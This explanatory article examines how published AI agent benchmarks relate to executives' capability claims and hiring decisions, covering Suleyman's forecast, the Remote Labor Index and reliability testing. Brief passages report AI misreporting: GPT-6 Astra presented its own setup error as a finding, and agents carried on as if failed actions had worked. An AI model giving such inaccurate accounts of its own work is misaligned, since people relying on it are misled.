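# Why executives act on AI capability claims that published agent benchmarks contradict

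## What counts as a contradiction between a claim and a benchmark

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to plan and carry out a multi-step task with little or no human help. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question, an agent takes a folder of files and an instruction and returns a finished spreadsheet, contract review or working program minutes or hours later. Companies buy agents for many kinds of office work, and some have frozen hiring or cut jobs because their executives expect agents to do the work. Researchers publish tests of how much of this work agents can complete, and the results often look a good deal worse than the claims the executives acted on.

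Executives who act on a claim that a benchmark seems to contradict may be making an error, responding to investors and competitors, or making a sound bet on a technology that improves every few months. But these explanations are needed only if the claim and the benchmark actually disagree, and often they don't.

### Agents, scaffolds and benchmarks

On its own, a language model only produces text. To act, it needs surrounding software called a scaffold, which gives it a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the scaffold runs the request and feeds the result back as new text. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or time runs out.

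A benchmark score depends partly on the scaffold, because the same model can do much better in one scaffold than in another. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, describes a desktop scaffold that ran on Linux. Photoshop does not work on Linux, so a model given a graphic design project had to use the free program GIMP instead. A low score from that set-up reflects both the model and the scaffold.

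An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, uses projects bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork, who had already completed them for real clients. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its output with what the freelancer delivered. One project was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five product animations from photographs, which the freelancer reported took 60 hours. The benchmark's main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects where evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

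### Three kinds of claim and six decisions

A *present claim* is a statement that AI can do some kind of work now. For example, Hinchcliffe (2026) writes in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, an analyst's essay for chief information officers and policymakers, that AI is already "completing entire remote-work projects unassisted". A benchmark can test this claim directly, and it turns out to be true of only some projects.

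A *forecast* is a statement that AI will do the work by a given date. No test of today's models can settle it.

A *report of use* is a statement that AI already does the work at the speaker's own company. *Why Executives May Be Overestimating The Speed Of AI's White-Collar Takeover* (Tsipursky, 2026) cites a survey in which 24% of business leaders said they were eliminating roles because AI could perform the work. The evidence for or against such a report is in the company's own records, such as what the agents delivered and how much of it somebody had to redo, and a public benchmark adds little to that evidence.

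Executives use all three to justify decisions that differ enormously in what they require. The decisions form a rough ladder:

| Decision | What has to be true | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Buy licences | Some employees get some use from the tool | Cancelling at renewal |
| Run a pilot | The tool has a fair chance of working, and someone will measure whether it did | Stopping |
| Deploy with human review | Running the agent, then checking and correcting its output, costs less than doing the work by hand | Returning to the old process while people still know it |
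| Deploy without review | Mistakes are rare enough or cheap enough to let through | Repairing whatever has already gone out |
| Freeze hiring | AI will cover the work of the people the company did not hire, by the time it needs them | Months of recruiting and training |
| Cut jobs | AI and the remaining staff can cover whole jobs, including the parts nobody wrote down | Rehiring, if the people and their knowledge are still available |

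A low score is not an argument against every row, because an agent that usually fails can still save money when people check its work. Suppose an agent delivers an acceptable result one time in six on projects that take a professional 30 hours, and the company checks every result, throws away the failures and has a person do those projects from scratch. The agent then saves an average of five hours per project (a sixth of 30), so it pays for itself if running it and checking its output together cost less than five hours' wages. That is easy for a product animation that a manager can watch in ten minutes, but may be impossible for a tax opinion. The same success rate gives no support to deploying the agent without review, and very little to cutting the jobs of the people who do the other five projects.

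Whether a decision contradicts a benchmark also depends on whether it rests on a claim about current capabilities or a forecast. A plausible claim about what AI can do now is enough to justify a pilot, but a hiring freeze depends on a forecast, because the person a company declines to hire today would have worked there for years. An executive can therefore accept every published score and still freeze hiring without contradicting any of them.

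### The four-part test

A benchmark score contradicts a claim only if both concern the same tasks, degree of autonomy, quality standard and date.

The three benchmarks that Brand and Burnham compared in February 2026 show how much the choice of tasks matters. On GDPval, which OpenAI built from the work of 44 occupations, experts rated the best model's output as good as or better than a professional's in 74% of comparisons. The top score was 30% on APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. People could therefore cite a benchmark result for or against the claim that AI could do professional work. The Remote Labor Index is weighted heavily towards multimedia projects that took freelancers 29 hours on average, while GDPval's tasks are mostly research and writing and took about seven.

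All three benchmarks require the agent to work autonomously. It gets one prompt, returns one set of outputs, and cannot ask a client questions. This setup fairly tests the claim that AI can do a project alone, but it has little bearing on the claim that a designer finishes sooner with AI. Much of what vendors promise is of the second kind.

Claims about AI can seem to contradict each other when they rely on different quality standards. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on a rubric that gave credit for each requirement met. In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including two newer ones, against the standard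 Epoch sets for an employee, and none met it. Someone who says that AI "does two-thirds of the job" and someone who says that it "can't do the job" could both accurately cite Epoch's tests.

Whether a benchmark contradicts a claim also depends on the date the claim refers to. A vendor might have said in October 2025 that agents could complete most freelance projects unaided and to a professional standard. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported that month that the best agent completed 2.5%. The claim and the benchmark match reasonably well on tasks, autonomy, standard and date, so this is as clear a contradiction as one is likely to find. The same result would not contradict a claim that agents could do this by 2027.

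A score that fails the test in one respect can still be evidence, and its strength depends on the direction of the mismatch. Benchmark tasks are mostly tidier than office work, with complete instructions and, in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, exactly the files the agent needs. Agents that fail at tidy tasks will probably fail at untidy ones too, so a low score is fairly good evidence of how they would do on harder work, unlike a high score. The main exception is a low score caused by a poor scaffold, because the same model could do better with better tools.

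### Suleyman's forecast

Mustafa Suleyman runs Microsoft AI, and Microsoft sells Copilot, one of the most widely used AI tools for office work. In an interview published by the Financial Times on 11 February 2026, he predicted "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". In his next sentence, as quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*, he gave lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people as examples of white-collar workers and said that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months.

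The claim contains two forecasts. "Human-level performance" describes what AI can do. "Will be fully automated", read literally, describes what companies will have AI do, which also depends on budgets, regulation and habit. The deadline applies to this second forecast. Benchmarks test only what AI can do, so even a perfect score wouldn't settle whether the second forecast is right.

Both became less precise within days. *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) quoted Suleyman accurately, but its headline changed "most tasks" to "all white-collar work". The article then contrasted his forecast with evidence that AI has had little effect so far, including a study by the evaluation group METR in which software developers took 20% longer with AI. That result counts against any claim made at the time of the study that AI made those developers faster. But it fails the test for contradicting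 Suleyman's forecast on both autonomy and date, because the developers were working with an assistant and he was talking about AI working alone, a year or more later.

The published benchmarks come closer, because their one-prompt set-up fits "fully automated" and the comparison with a professional's work in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index fits "human-level". The first difficulty is that "most professional tasks" covers far more than any of the three benchmarks samples. Of the four professions Suleyman named, only law is among the three fields in APEX-Agents. GDPval is the broadest, and if its tasks represented professional work, its 74% would mean that the first half of the forecast had come true before Suleyman made it. But Brand and Burnham say that high scores on these benchmarks would not imply the automation of whole professions. They expect such scores to change how people work,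 with more delegating and checking.

The second difficulty is the date. The claim is about the period 12 to 18 months after the interview, February to August 2027, so no benchmark score from 2026 can refute it.

A low benchmark score can make a forecast less likely to come true, because scores would probably be higher by now if the forecast were on course. Suppose someone gave the forecast a one-in-five chance, and thought a score as low as the one just published was half as likely if the forecast were on course as if it were not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, would lower that chance to one in nine, which is a real drop but far from a refutation.

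How far to move depends mostly on how fast scores rise. In *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, a June episode of The Verge's podcast Decoder, Suleyman argues that each tenfold increase in computing power has brought a fairly steady gain on benchmarks, and expects the next few to do the same. Suleyman and the sceptics use the same sort of evidence, but Suleyman looks at how fast scores are rising, while the sceptics look at how high they are now. The best Remote Labor Index result rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in the Center for AI Safety's 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which also used stronger scaffolds, and then to a reported 41.3% in November. February's 4% was therefore a very poor guide to scores at the end of the year.

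The slope is good evidence about tasks that resemble the benchmarks, but much poorer evidence about other tasks. Decoder's interviewer objected that a computer can run a program to see whether it works, but can't test a legal brief that way. Suleyman replied that good code also takes judgement, and that models had reached human level at conversation even though it has no automatic check either. Asked how anyone would measure that, Suleyman described receiving a daily briefing from an AI assistant that was better than a chief of staff could produce, and pointed to the many people who use chatbots for advice and support. These examples are weak support for a forecast about most professional tasks.

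The forecast has also changed. When the same interviewer read the February quotation back and asked whether lawyers and accountants would have no jobs in a year, Suleyman answered, "I said tasks. So that does not mean jobs." *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* (Okemwa, 2026) treated this as a reversal. Suleyman was right that the February wording says "tasks", but his examples in June were emails and slide decks, "narrow administrative menial tasks", and "most, if not all, professional tasks" covers much more than that. On 7 December 2026 Suleyman said models would exceed human performance on "many, if not most" digital knowledge-work tasks, probably in 2027 and certainly by 2028. *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) called this version slightly roomier. "Many" is a weak claim, and by some benchmarks models already satisfy it.

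### The survey of 933 leaders

In the month of the original interview, a careers website asked 933 US executives and directors involved in hiring and workforce decisions whether they agreed with Suleyman's prediction that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Sixty percent agreed (31% strongly and 29% somewhat), 32% disagreed, and the rest were unsure.

The statement they agreed with was already stronger than Suleyman's, because it referred to "most white-collar work" instead of "most of those tasks". The published summary uses "work" and "jobs" interchangeably, and later accounts, including Tsipursky's, refer to jobs. To automate a job fully, AI must do nearly all of its tasks and also whatever connects them, so the claim about jobs is almost certainly no more likely to be true than the claim about tasks, and probably much less likely. Narayanan (2026) goes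 further in *What will be left for us to work on?*, arguing that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Low benchmark scores are therefore stronger evidence against the statement put to the 933 leaders than against Suleyman's, though the deadline means neither can be shown false until 2027.

It is also unclear how much the 60% believed the statement they agreed with. People tend to agree with survey statements, and this one was attributed to a famous person. Julia Toothacre, the survey firm's chief career strategist, told Tsipursky that the figure was partly aspirational, because senior leaders hear sweeping predictions and turn them into assumed business targets. Plans from about the same time were more modest. Fortune (2026) reported in March that 44% of some 750 US finance chiefs planned any AI-related job cuts. The two surveys asked different people different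 questions, so the comparison is loose, but if most finance chiefs had expected most office jobs to be gone by August 2027, more of them would presumably have planned cuts.

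## What agent benchmarks measure and where the scores stand

Most AI benchmarks test narrow tasks, such as fixing a bug or solving a mathematics problem, according to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*. A smaller group tests whole pieces of paid work, and these come closest to measuring what a company wants to know before giving an agent a job. The Remote Labor Index is the strictest of the well-known benchmarks in this group.

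### How the Remote Labor Index works

To build the index, Mazeika and colleagues paid 358 freelancers an average of $41 per past project. They collected 550 projects this way, then filtered and cleaned them and added others from a few more sources, for a final set of 240. The same professional supplied each project's brief, input files and finished deliverable, so the brief and files should contain everything needed to do the job. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some much larger projects raise the averages to 29 hours and $633.

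Besides the brief and the input files, the agent receives a list of file formats that the evaluators can open. A human evaluator gives its work one of three marks, with a written reason:

- 1: it satisfies the brief less well than the freelancer's work, or is so much worse that a reasonable client would not accept it
- 2: it satisfies the brief as well, and a reasonable client would accept it
- 3: it meets the standard for a 2 and is better overall

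A score of 2 or 3 counts towards the automation rate. An animation missing only its final scene probably doesn't count, just as an empty folder wouldn't.

The researchers first tried checklists of requirements for each project but dropped them because a deliverable, particularly a design, could meet every requirement and still fall short of professional standards.

The index leaves out a good deal of office work. The researchers excluded projects that need conversation with a client, projects whose success takes months to show (such as improving a website's search ranking), and back-end programming, which evaluators can't easily inspect in a browser. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Agents are good at programming, so excluding back-end work probably lowers the score, but they are probably worse at dealing with a vague client, so excluding client conversation probably raises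 it.

Human freelancers would score below 100% if their work were measured by the automation rate, so an AI could match them without reaching 100%. A second freelancer of equal skill would sometimes do worse than the first and fail. Nobody knows how far below 100% the human score is, because each project has only one human deliverable and nobody judged a second freelancer's attempt against it.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

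Manus, a commercial agent, achieved the 2.5% score from October 2025. The table lists that score, later scores that set a record, and any others published alongside a record.

| Published | Model | Automation rate | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | Its own scaffold |
| By July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | Claude Cowork |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Codex CLI with a critic, $50 per project |
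| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Claude Code with a critic, $50 per project |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Claude Code with a critic, $150 per project |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | "High" effort setting |

The July models were better than their predecessors, but they also had more help. The Center for AI Safety ran them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to programmers, and added a tool for clicking and typing in desktop programs. Each agent had a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a powerful graphics processor when a task needed one. Because agents tend to rate their own output too highly, the Center added a second agent as a critic. It opened the finished files, took screenshots and compared them with the brief as a demanding client would. The first agent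 then revised its work until the critic approved it or the budget ran out.

Part of the rise from 4.17% to 15.8% therefore comes from the testers spending and building more, and the Center has not separated this from improvement in the models. The July results are easier to compare with each other because the set-ups were almost the same. Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8, though its budget was three times as large because its tokens (the units of text that a model's maker charges for) cost more.

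The budgets also matter for savings. The $150 figure is a ceiling and many runs may cost less, but it is three-quarters of the median price of the freelancers' work, before the cost of checking. The automation rate does not account for cost. Mazeika and colleagues defined a separate measure, autoflation, which is the percentage by which the total bill for the 240 projects falls if a buyer always picks the cheapest acceptable deliverable, human or AI.

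Fable 5's score first appeared as 16.1%, for example in the newsletter Import AI (2026). According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects. The Center said that the missing 22 were spread evenly over fields and difficulty, and that the score would still be 14.6% if Fable 5 failed them all. Both scores correspond to 35 successes. The current 15.8% corresponds to 38 successes out of 240, so it seems that the evaluators later ran the remaining projects and Fable 5 passed three of them.

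The Center also published examples of the work, including three by Fable 5, none of which would have passed as finished work. One client wanted an existing engagement ring remodelled with a different stone. Fable 5's version was much better than those of earlier models, but up close the prongs holding the stone were crude. Another client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a handsome picture made with an image generator, next to an untextured, misshapen 3D model.

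### Why people still do the judging

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with an automated judge. The judge was an agent that opened both deliverables in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center used four earlier systems to set the judge's threshold so that it passed about 3% of their work, close to the 3.3% that human evaluators had passed. It then ran the judge, unchanged, on two newer models.

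Human evaluators gave GPT-5.5 a score of 6.25%, while the automated judge gave it 17.9%. For Opus 4.8, the scores were 8.3% and 18.8%. The judge still put the models in nearly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.90), so it can help show which of two models is better, but it can't be used to decide whether a model is good enough.

The Center's explanation is that judging these projects takes the same skills as doing them. To catch the fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look at the shape of the room, and current agents are worst at operating such programs. If that is right, the error may well grow as agents' work looks more polished. It also means that anyone quoting a score on this kind of task needs to know who or what marked the work.

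### The 41.3% result

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. In the benchmark table on its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model scores 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic doesn't say on the page who ran the evaluation, how many projects it covered, or what scaffold and budget it used. For methods, Anthropic refers readers to the system card, the long technical document that accompanies a release.

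The evaluators probably scored all 240 projects, including the ten that Mazeika and colleagues have published. All four percentages match whole numbers of projects out of 240 (99, 51, 50 and 43), but two of them match no whole number out of the 230 private projects. Because most projects are private, Anthropic could hardly have got a score without help from the Center for AI Safety or Scale, whose staff run the human evaluations for the index.

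That doesn't confirm that people graded the work. If an automated judge like the Center's graded it, the true figure could be less than half as high. Fable 5.1's score of 17.9% is some evidence against this, because human evaluators gave its predecessor, Fable 5, 15.8% in July. A judge that doubled or tripled scores would probably have given Fable 5.1 a much higher score.

The standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* projects is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If evaluators did score all 240 projects, the result of 99 successes, or 41%, has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points and a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 47%. Fable 5.2's lead of 48 projects over Opus 5.5 is far too large to be luck, but Opus 5.5's lead of one project over GPT-6 Astra is too small to show a difference between them.

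The interval accounts only for chance in which projects were included in the benchmark. Evaluators also make mistakes, and there is little evidence on how many. Mazeika and colleagues reported that evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. But nearly every project failed in 2025, so someone who rejected everything without looking would have agreed with 97.5% of the verdicts on the best agent. With scores near 40%, a new agreement figure would be much more informative.

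In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, a review of the model, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the jump alone that Fable 5.2 can handle tasks that were previously impossible. That seems right, given the size of the jump. Fable 5.2 also failed 141 of the 240 projects, and a company that gave it all of them would have had to find out which ones it had failed.

### Time horizons

The evaluation group METR popularised another measure of what agents can do, called the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve of how a model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a stated success rate, often 50%. A two-hour horizon at 50% means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

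Time horizons appeal to executives because they seem to convert directly into staff time. The conversion works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety checked this on the Remote Labor Index, where freelancers had reported their hours, and found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly. The Center therefore doesn't report a time horizon for the index.

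The assumption holds better in coding. A software company can learn something from a model's time horizon, but an architecture firm can't conclude from a six-hour horizon that the model will complete half of the firm's six-hour jobs.

METR's recent judgements also draw on other evidence. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 (the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards) to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, where a clear test shows whether the answer is right. It based this mainly on one task, training a small language model faster, and on information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

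### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI first tested models on the work of one employee, senior researcher Anson Ho. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, Ho gave AI several of his own tasks, such as rebuilding an interactive web page for an economic model and moving an article from Google Docs to two websites. A task counted as completed only if Ho would want to use the result in practice. The AI failed all of them. When moving the article, it transferred some of the text but handled the footnotes badly.

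The larger version came in October 2026 and covered six models and 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got roughly what a new employee would get, including background documents, its own workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

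Hong and colleagues reported an average score of 65% for the two best models. The models did well on clearly defined parts, such as coding and data analysis, but badly where they had to use judgement or pick up a style from examples. Fable 5.1 had many of Epoch's published graphics to learn from, but produced a chart with too much information. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

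The false finding is a worse mistake than the cluttered chart for anyone relying on the work. A manager can see the clutter at a glance, but to catch the false finding, somebody has to investigate why so many answers are missing from the experiment.

The one clear success was a basic chart-making task. Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch dropped the task from the test, and its staff now partly automate that step. This is a small case of a company acting on its own test results. Because the task was dropped, the 65% leaves out something the models can do. A test that drops tasks once agents have mastered them will tend to understate how much of the organisation's work agents can take over.

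Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, were among the models that fell short of Epoch's employee standard in Hong's November follow-up.

### What 65% of the requirements is worth

An agent that meets 65% of requirements may finish far fewer than 65% of jobs. If a job has ten requirements and the agent has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, its chance of meeting all ten is about 1.3%, or one job in 74. An executive who hears "65%" may reasonably picture an agent that finishes about two jobs in three.

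The relationship gets steep near the top:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

An agent's rubric score can climb for a long time while it still finishes few jobs, and then a few more points can greatly increase the number it finishes. Hong and colleagues expect a similar pattern in the economy, with people handing over each task as AI meets the full standard for it.

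Real requirements are not independent, though, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. Failures often cluster. An agent that misreads the brief will miss several requirements at once, and one bad setting spoiled both GPT-6 Astra's data and its conclusions. When failures cluster, more jobs meet every requirement for the same average score. In the extreme case, where each attempt meets either every requirement or none, a 65% average means that 65% of jobs are finished.

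Requirements also differ in difficulty, which has the opposite effect. An agent that always meets the easy ones and never meets the hardest can average 65% without finishing a single job. Hong and colleagues suspect that their scores partly reflect success on easier items. For example, they say that AI can generate promising research directions, but that turning these into experiments someone could run is harder.

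A 65% average is thus compatible with any share of finished jobs from zero to 65%, so finished jobs have to be counted separately. Hong and colleagues write that all the work on Epoch's tasks would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a human had submitted it. Some of that work may still have saved time, because fixing a draft can be quicker than starting from nothing. The rubric score doesn't measure the time saved, since a missing label and a false finding might each lose one item but take very different amounts of time to fix.

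Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 lists a rubric test next to the Remote Labor Index, which shows the difference between the two in current models. AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, has both a rubric score and an Elo rating. The Elo rating is computed from head-to-head comparisons, and a higher rating means more wins.

| Model | Remote Labor Index | AA-Briefcase rubric | AA-Briefcase Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
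| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 66.1% | 1785 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 61.2% | 1800 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 52.0% | 1569 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 61.5% | 1669 |

The rubric score rose by less than five points from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, while the share of accepted freelance projects more than doubled. GPT-6 Astra is nine points behind Opus 5.5 on the rubric but level with it on accepted projects. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the scoring rule can't explain the whole mismatch, but nobody could have predicted the rubric scores from the shares of accepted projects.

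### GDPval and APEX-Agents

Mazeika and colleagues take high scores on GDPval, such as February's 74%, as a sign of how much AI could help people at work. They don't think the benchmark can measure the automation of whole projects.

More recent GDPval results tend to compare models with each other. Mowshowitz notes that Opus 5.5 still has the edge over Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA, the version run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as it does in the Elo column above. A ranking like this helps a buyer choose between two models but doesn't show whether either would satisfy the buyer's clients.

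Researchers also disagree about which work such a benchmark should sample. OpenAI chose GDPval's fields by their share of the economy. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that this is a mistake, because AI's effects are very uneven and many tasks don't justify the price of a top model. They built GDPx from 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and deliberately left out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra leads on it overall but does badly at software engineering. Their approach makes sense for following the most advanced models, but GDPval, which includes routine occupations, is more useful to someone deciding whether to replace a back office.

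The company Mercor makes APEX-Agents, on which the best model scored 30% in February, and a software test called APEX-SWE. Its results for Claude Fable 5 show that a score can fall while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after its June debut and later re-released it with a new safety filter that passes suspicious-looking requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. The filter also catches harmless coding requests. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the re-released model solved 54.8% of APEX-SWE tasks on the first attempt, down about ten points from June, while its results on professional-services tasks hardly changed.

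Testers have had to decide how to score requests that a model's filters flag. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, a flagged request sent through Anthropic's programming interface produced a refusal, which the tester could count as a failure or send on to Opus 4.8. Counting a failure understates what the model can do, while sending the request on credits it with another model's work. A company that buys access also configures how flagged requests are handled, so the score that applies to it depends on its settings.

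### One model, several verdicts

Depending on the test, the same model can look superhuman or unready. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the twin versions of one model, solved two open problems in black hole physics before their release. They also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. Few if any people could do either. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. In the same month, Epoch found that the model could not do Epoch's own office work to the standard of an employee.

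GPT-6 Astra's scores vary widely with the task and its difficulty. It wins 98% of its runs of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, at the basic setting. At the hardest setting, Mantell and Stewart report that it wins 17%, while top human players win an estimated 85%. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, it scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. It scores 20.8% on whole freelance projects. A salesperson and a sceptic could therefore describe the model very differently by citing different published scores, all of them accurate.

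Part of the explanation is probably how easily the work can be checked. A proof checker immediately shows whether a step is valid, and a game shows whether the model has won, so the model can try again until it succeeds. Fable 5.1 had no comparable check to show that its chart was cluttered, and GPT-6 Astra had none to show that its finding came from its own mistake.

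## Why a benchmark score differs from performance in use

The deployment gap is the difference between a system's benchmark score and its results in an organisation's daily work. Agents usually do worse in daily work because it contains difficulties that test designers leave out, but they can do better because companies can give them help that testers don't.

### Shorter requests

Coding benchmarks mostly reuse bug reports and feature requests from public software projects. These reports and requests tend to be long and well organised, while a developer at work may type one line saying that the program crashes. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,229 benchmark problems with 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents. In 88% of the real requests, the developer stated the problem and little or nothing else. Only 7% of the benchmark problems gave so little detail.

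The researchers then shortened 381 of the benchmark problems to match the style of the real requests and ran seven models on both versions. Success rates fell by 6.4 percentage points on average, mostly because of missing information rather than casual wording. For bug fixes, stating what the program should do instead raised the success rate by about eight points, while including steps for reproducing the bug made no measurable difference.

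Six points is a modest gap, and it may overstate the loss in everyday coding, where a developer who sees a bad result can reply. But a user who doesn't look closely may not notice the problem. In *AM-Bench* (2026), agents completed slightly more tasks when the request left out the user's constraints than when it included them, but every completed run without stated constraints failed the constraint check.

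### Missing context

The loss is much larger when the agent can't work out the missing information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withholds something the agent needs for a database query or a software task, and provides a tool for asking a human. With all the information up front, models solved 86–91% of the database tasks and 64–88% of the software tasks in at least one of three attempts. When models had to decide whether to ask, the best one solved 38% of the database tasks and 12% of the software tasks.

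Performance fell more on the software tasks, apparently because the models had learned so much about general engineering practice. They filled in missing instructions with confident guesses based on common patterns, and those guesses were wrong for the particular task. These results date from April 2026, and newer models may ask for missing details more readily. But an agent that scores 88% with complete instructions could still be a poor choice for a department that never writes its rules down.

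### Ninety per cent, eight times in a row

If runs are independent, an agent that succeeds on 90% of them has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row. A company that gives it eight jobs a day would then see at least one failure on more than half of days.

The 43% applies to eight different jobs drawn at random from the same mix. If the agent does the same job eight times, its chance of succeeding every time depends on how its failures are distributed across kinds of job. An agent that always succeeds at nine kinds of job and always fails at a tenth has a 90% chance of eight successes in a row on a kind picked at random. For real agents, the chance is somewhere between 43% and 90%.

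Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested agents on 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. They ran each task 20 times and checked the company's database afterwards, so an agent got no credit for telling a customer it had issued a refund if it hadn't. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of runs, and on 47.5% of tasks it succeeded all 20 times. If every run of every task had an independent 66.5% chance of success, the second figure would have been about 0.03%. Opus 5 therefore does a large share of the tasks dependably. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, succeeded on 51.7% of runs but managed all 20 on only 10.9% of tasks.

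Other tests with repeated runs agree that failures cluster:

- In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), leading models lost only 1.8 to 3.8 points when a task counted only if all five runs succeeded. The small model GPT-5.4 mini lost 26.3.
- In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 85.5% and passed 78.2% of tasks on all three runs, against the 63% that independence would predict.
- *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives a less comfortable result. Of 24 tasks that an agent passed at least once in five runs, it passed only 12 every time.

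For repeated jobs, then, the eight-in-a-row arithmetic is too pessimistic about the best models. This seems to conflict with *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models and found that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Part of the difference comes from the paper's measure of consistency, which treats an agent that always fails a task as just as consistent as one that always succeeds. The measure can therefore stay flat while the number of tasks that models complete dependably grows. The paper also found that many models remain sensitive to rewording of the same instruction, which simple reruns don't test.

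When an agent's failures cluster in certain jobs, a company can find the dependable jobs by testing and delegate only those. The testing needs a fair number of runs per job, because an agent with a true success rate of 86% would still pass 20 in a row about one time in 20.

A company also needs to test agents on the kind of work it does. On Li and colleagues' tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.6% in retail and 8.3% in car insurance. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases in which good test results didn't carry over to use. In some of them, an average had hidden failures at particular sites or for particular groups. Mondal and Bhardwaj chose the cases to illustrate the problem, so the collection doesn't show how common it is.

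### Existing systems

Company databases are full of small oddities that employees learn to work around. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 150 customer-support tasks in a simulated online shop for computer parts. The best model of December 2025 failed about 40% of them. In one task, a customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the database stored as "VortexLabs". Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models searched for the name with the space, found nothing and reported that the shop didn't carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched again by product name.

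Li and colleagues found the same sort of failure on a larger scale. Across 14 models, about 80% of failures came from agents not recovering after a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful search. Sometimes the agent carried on as if the action had worked.

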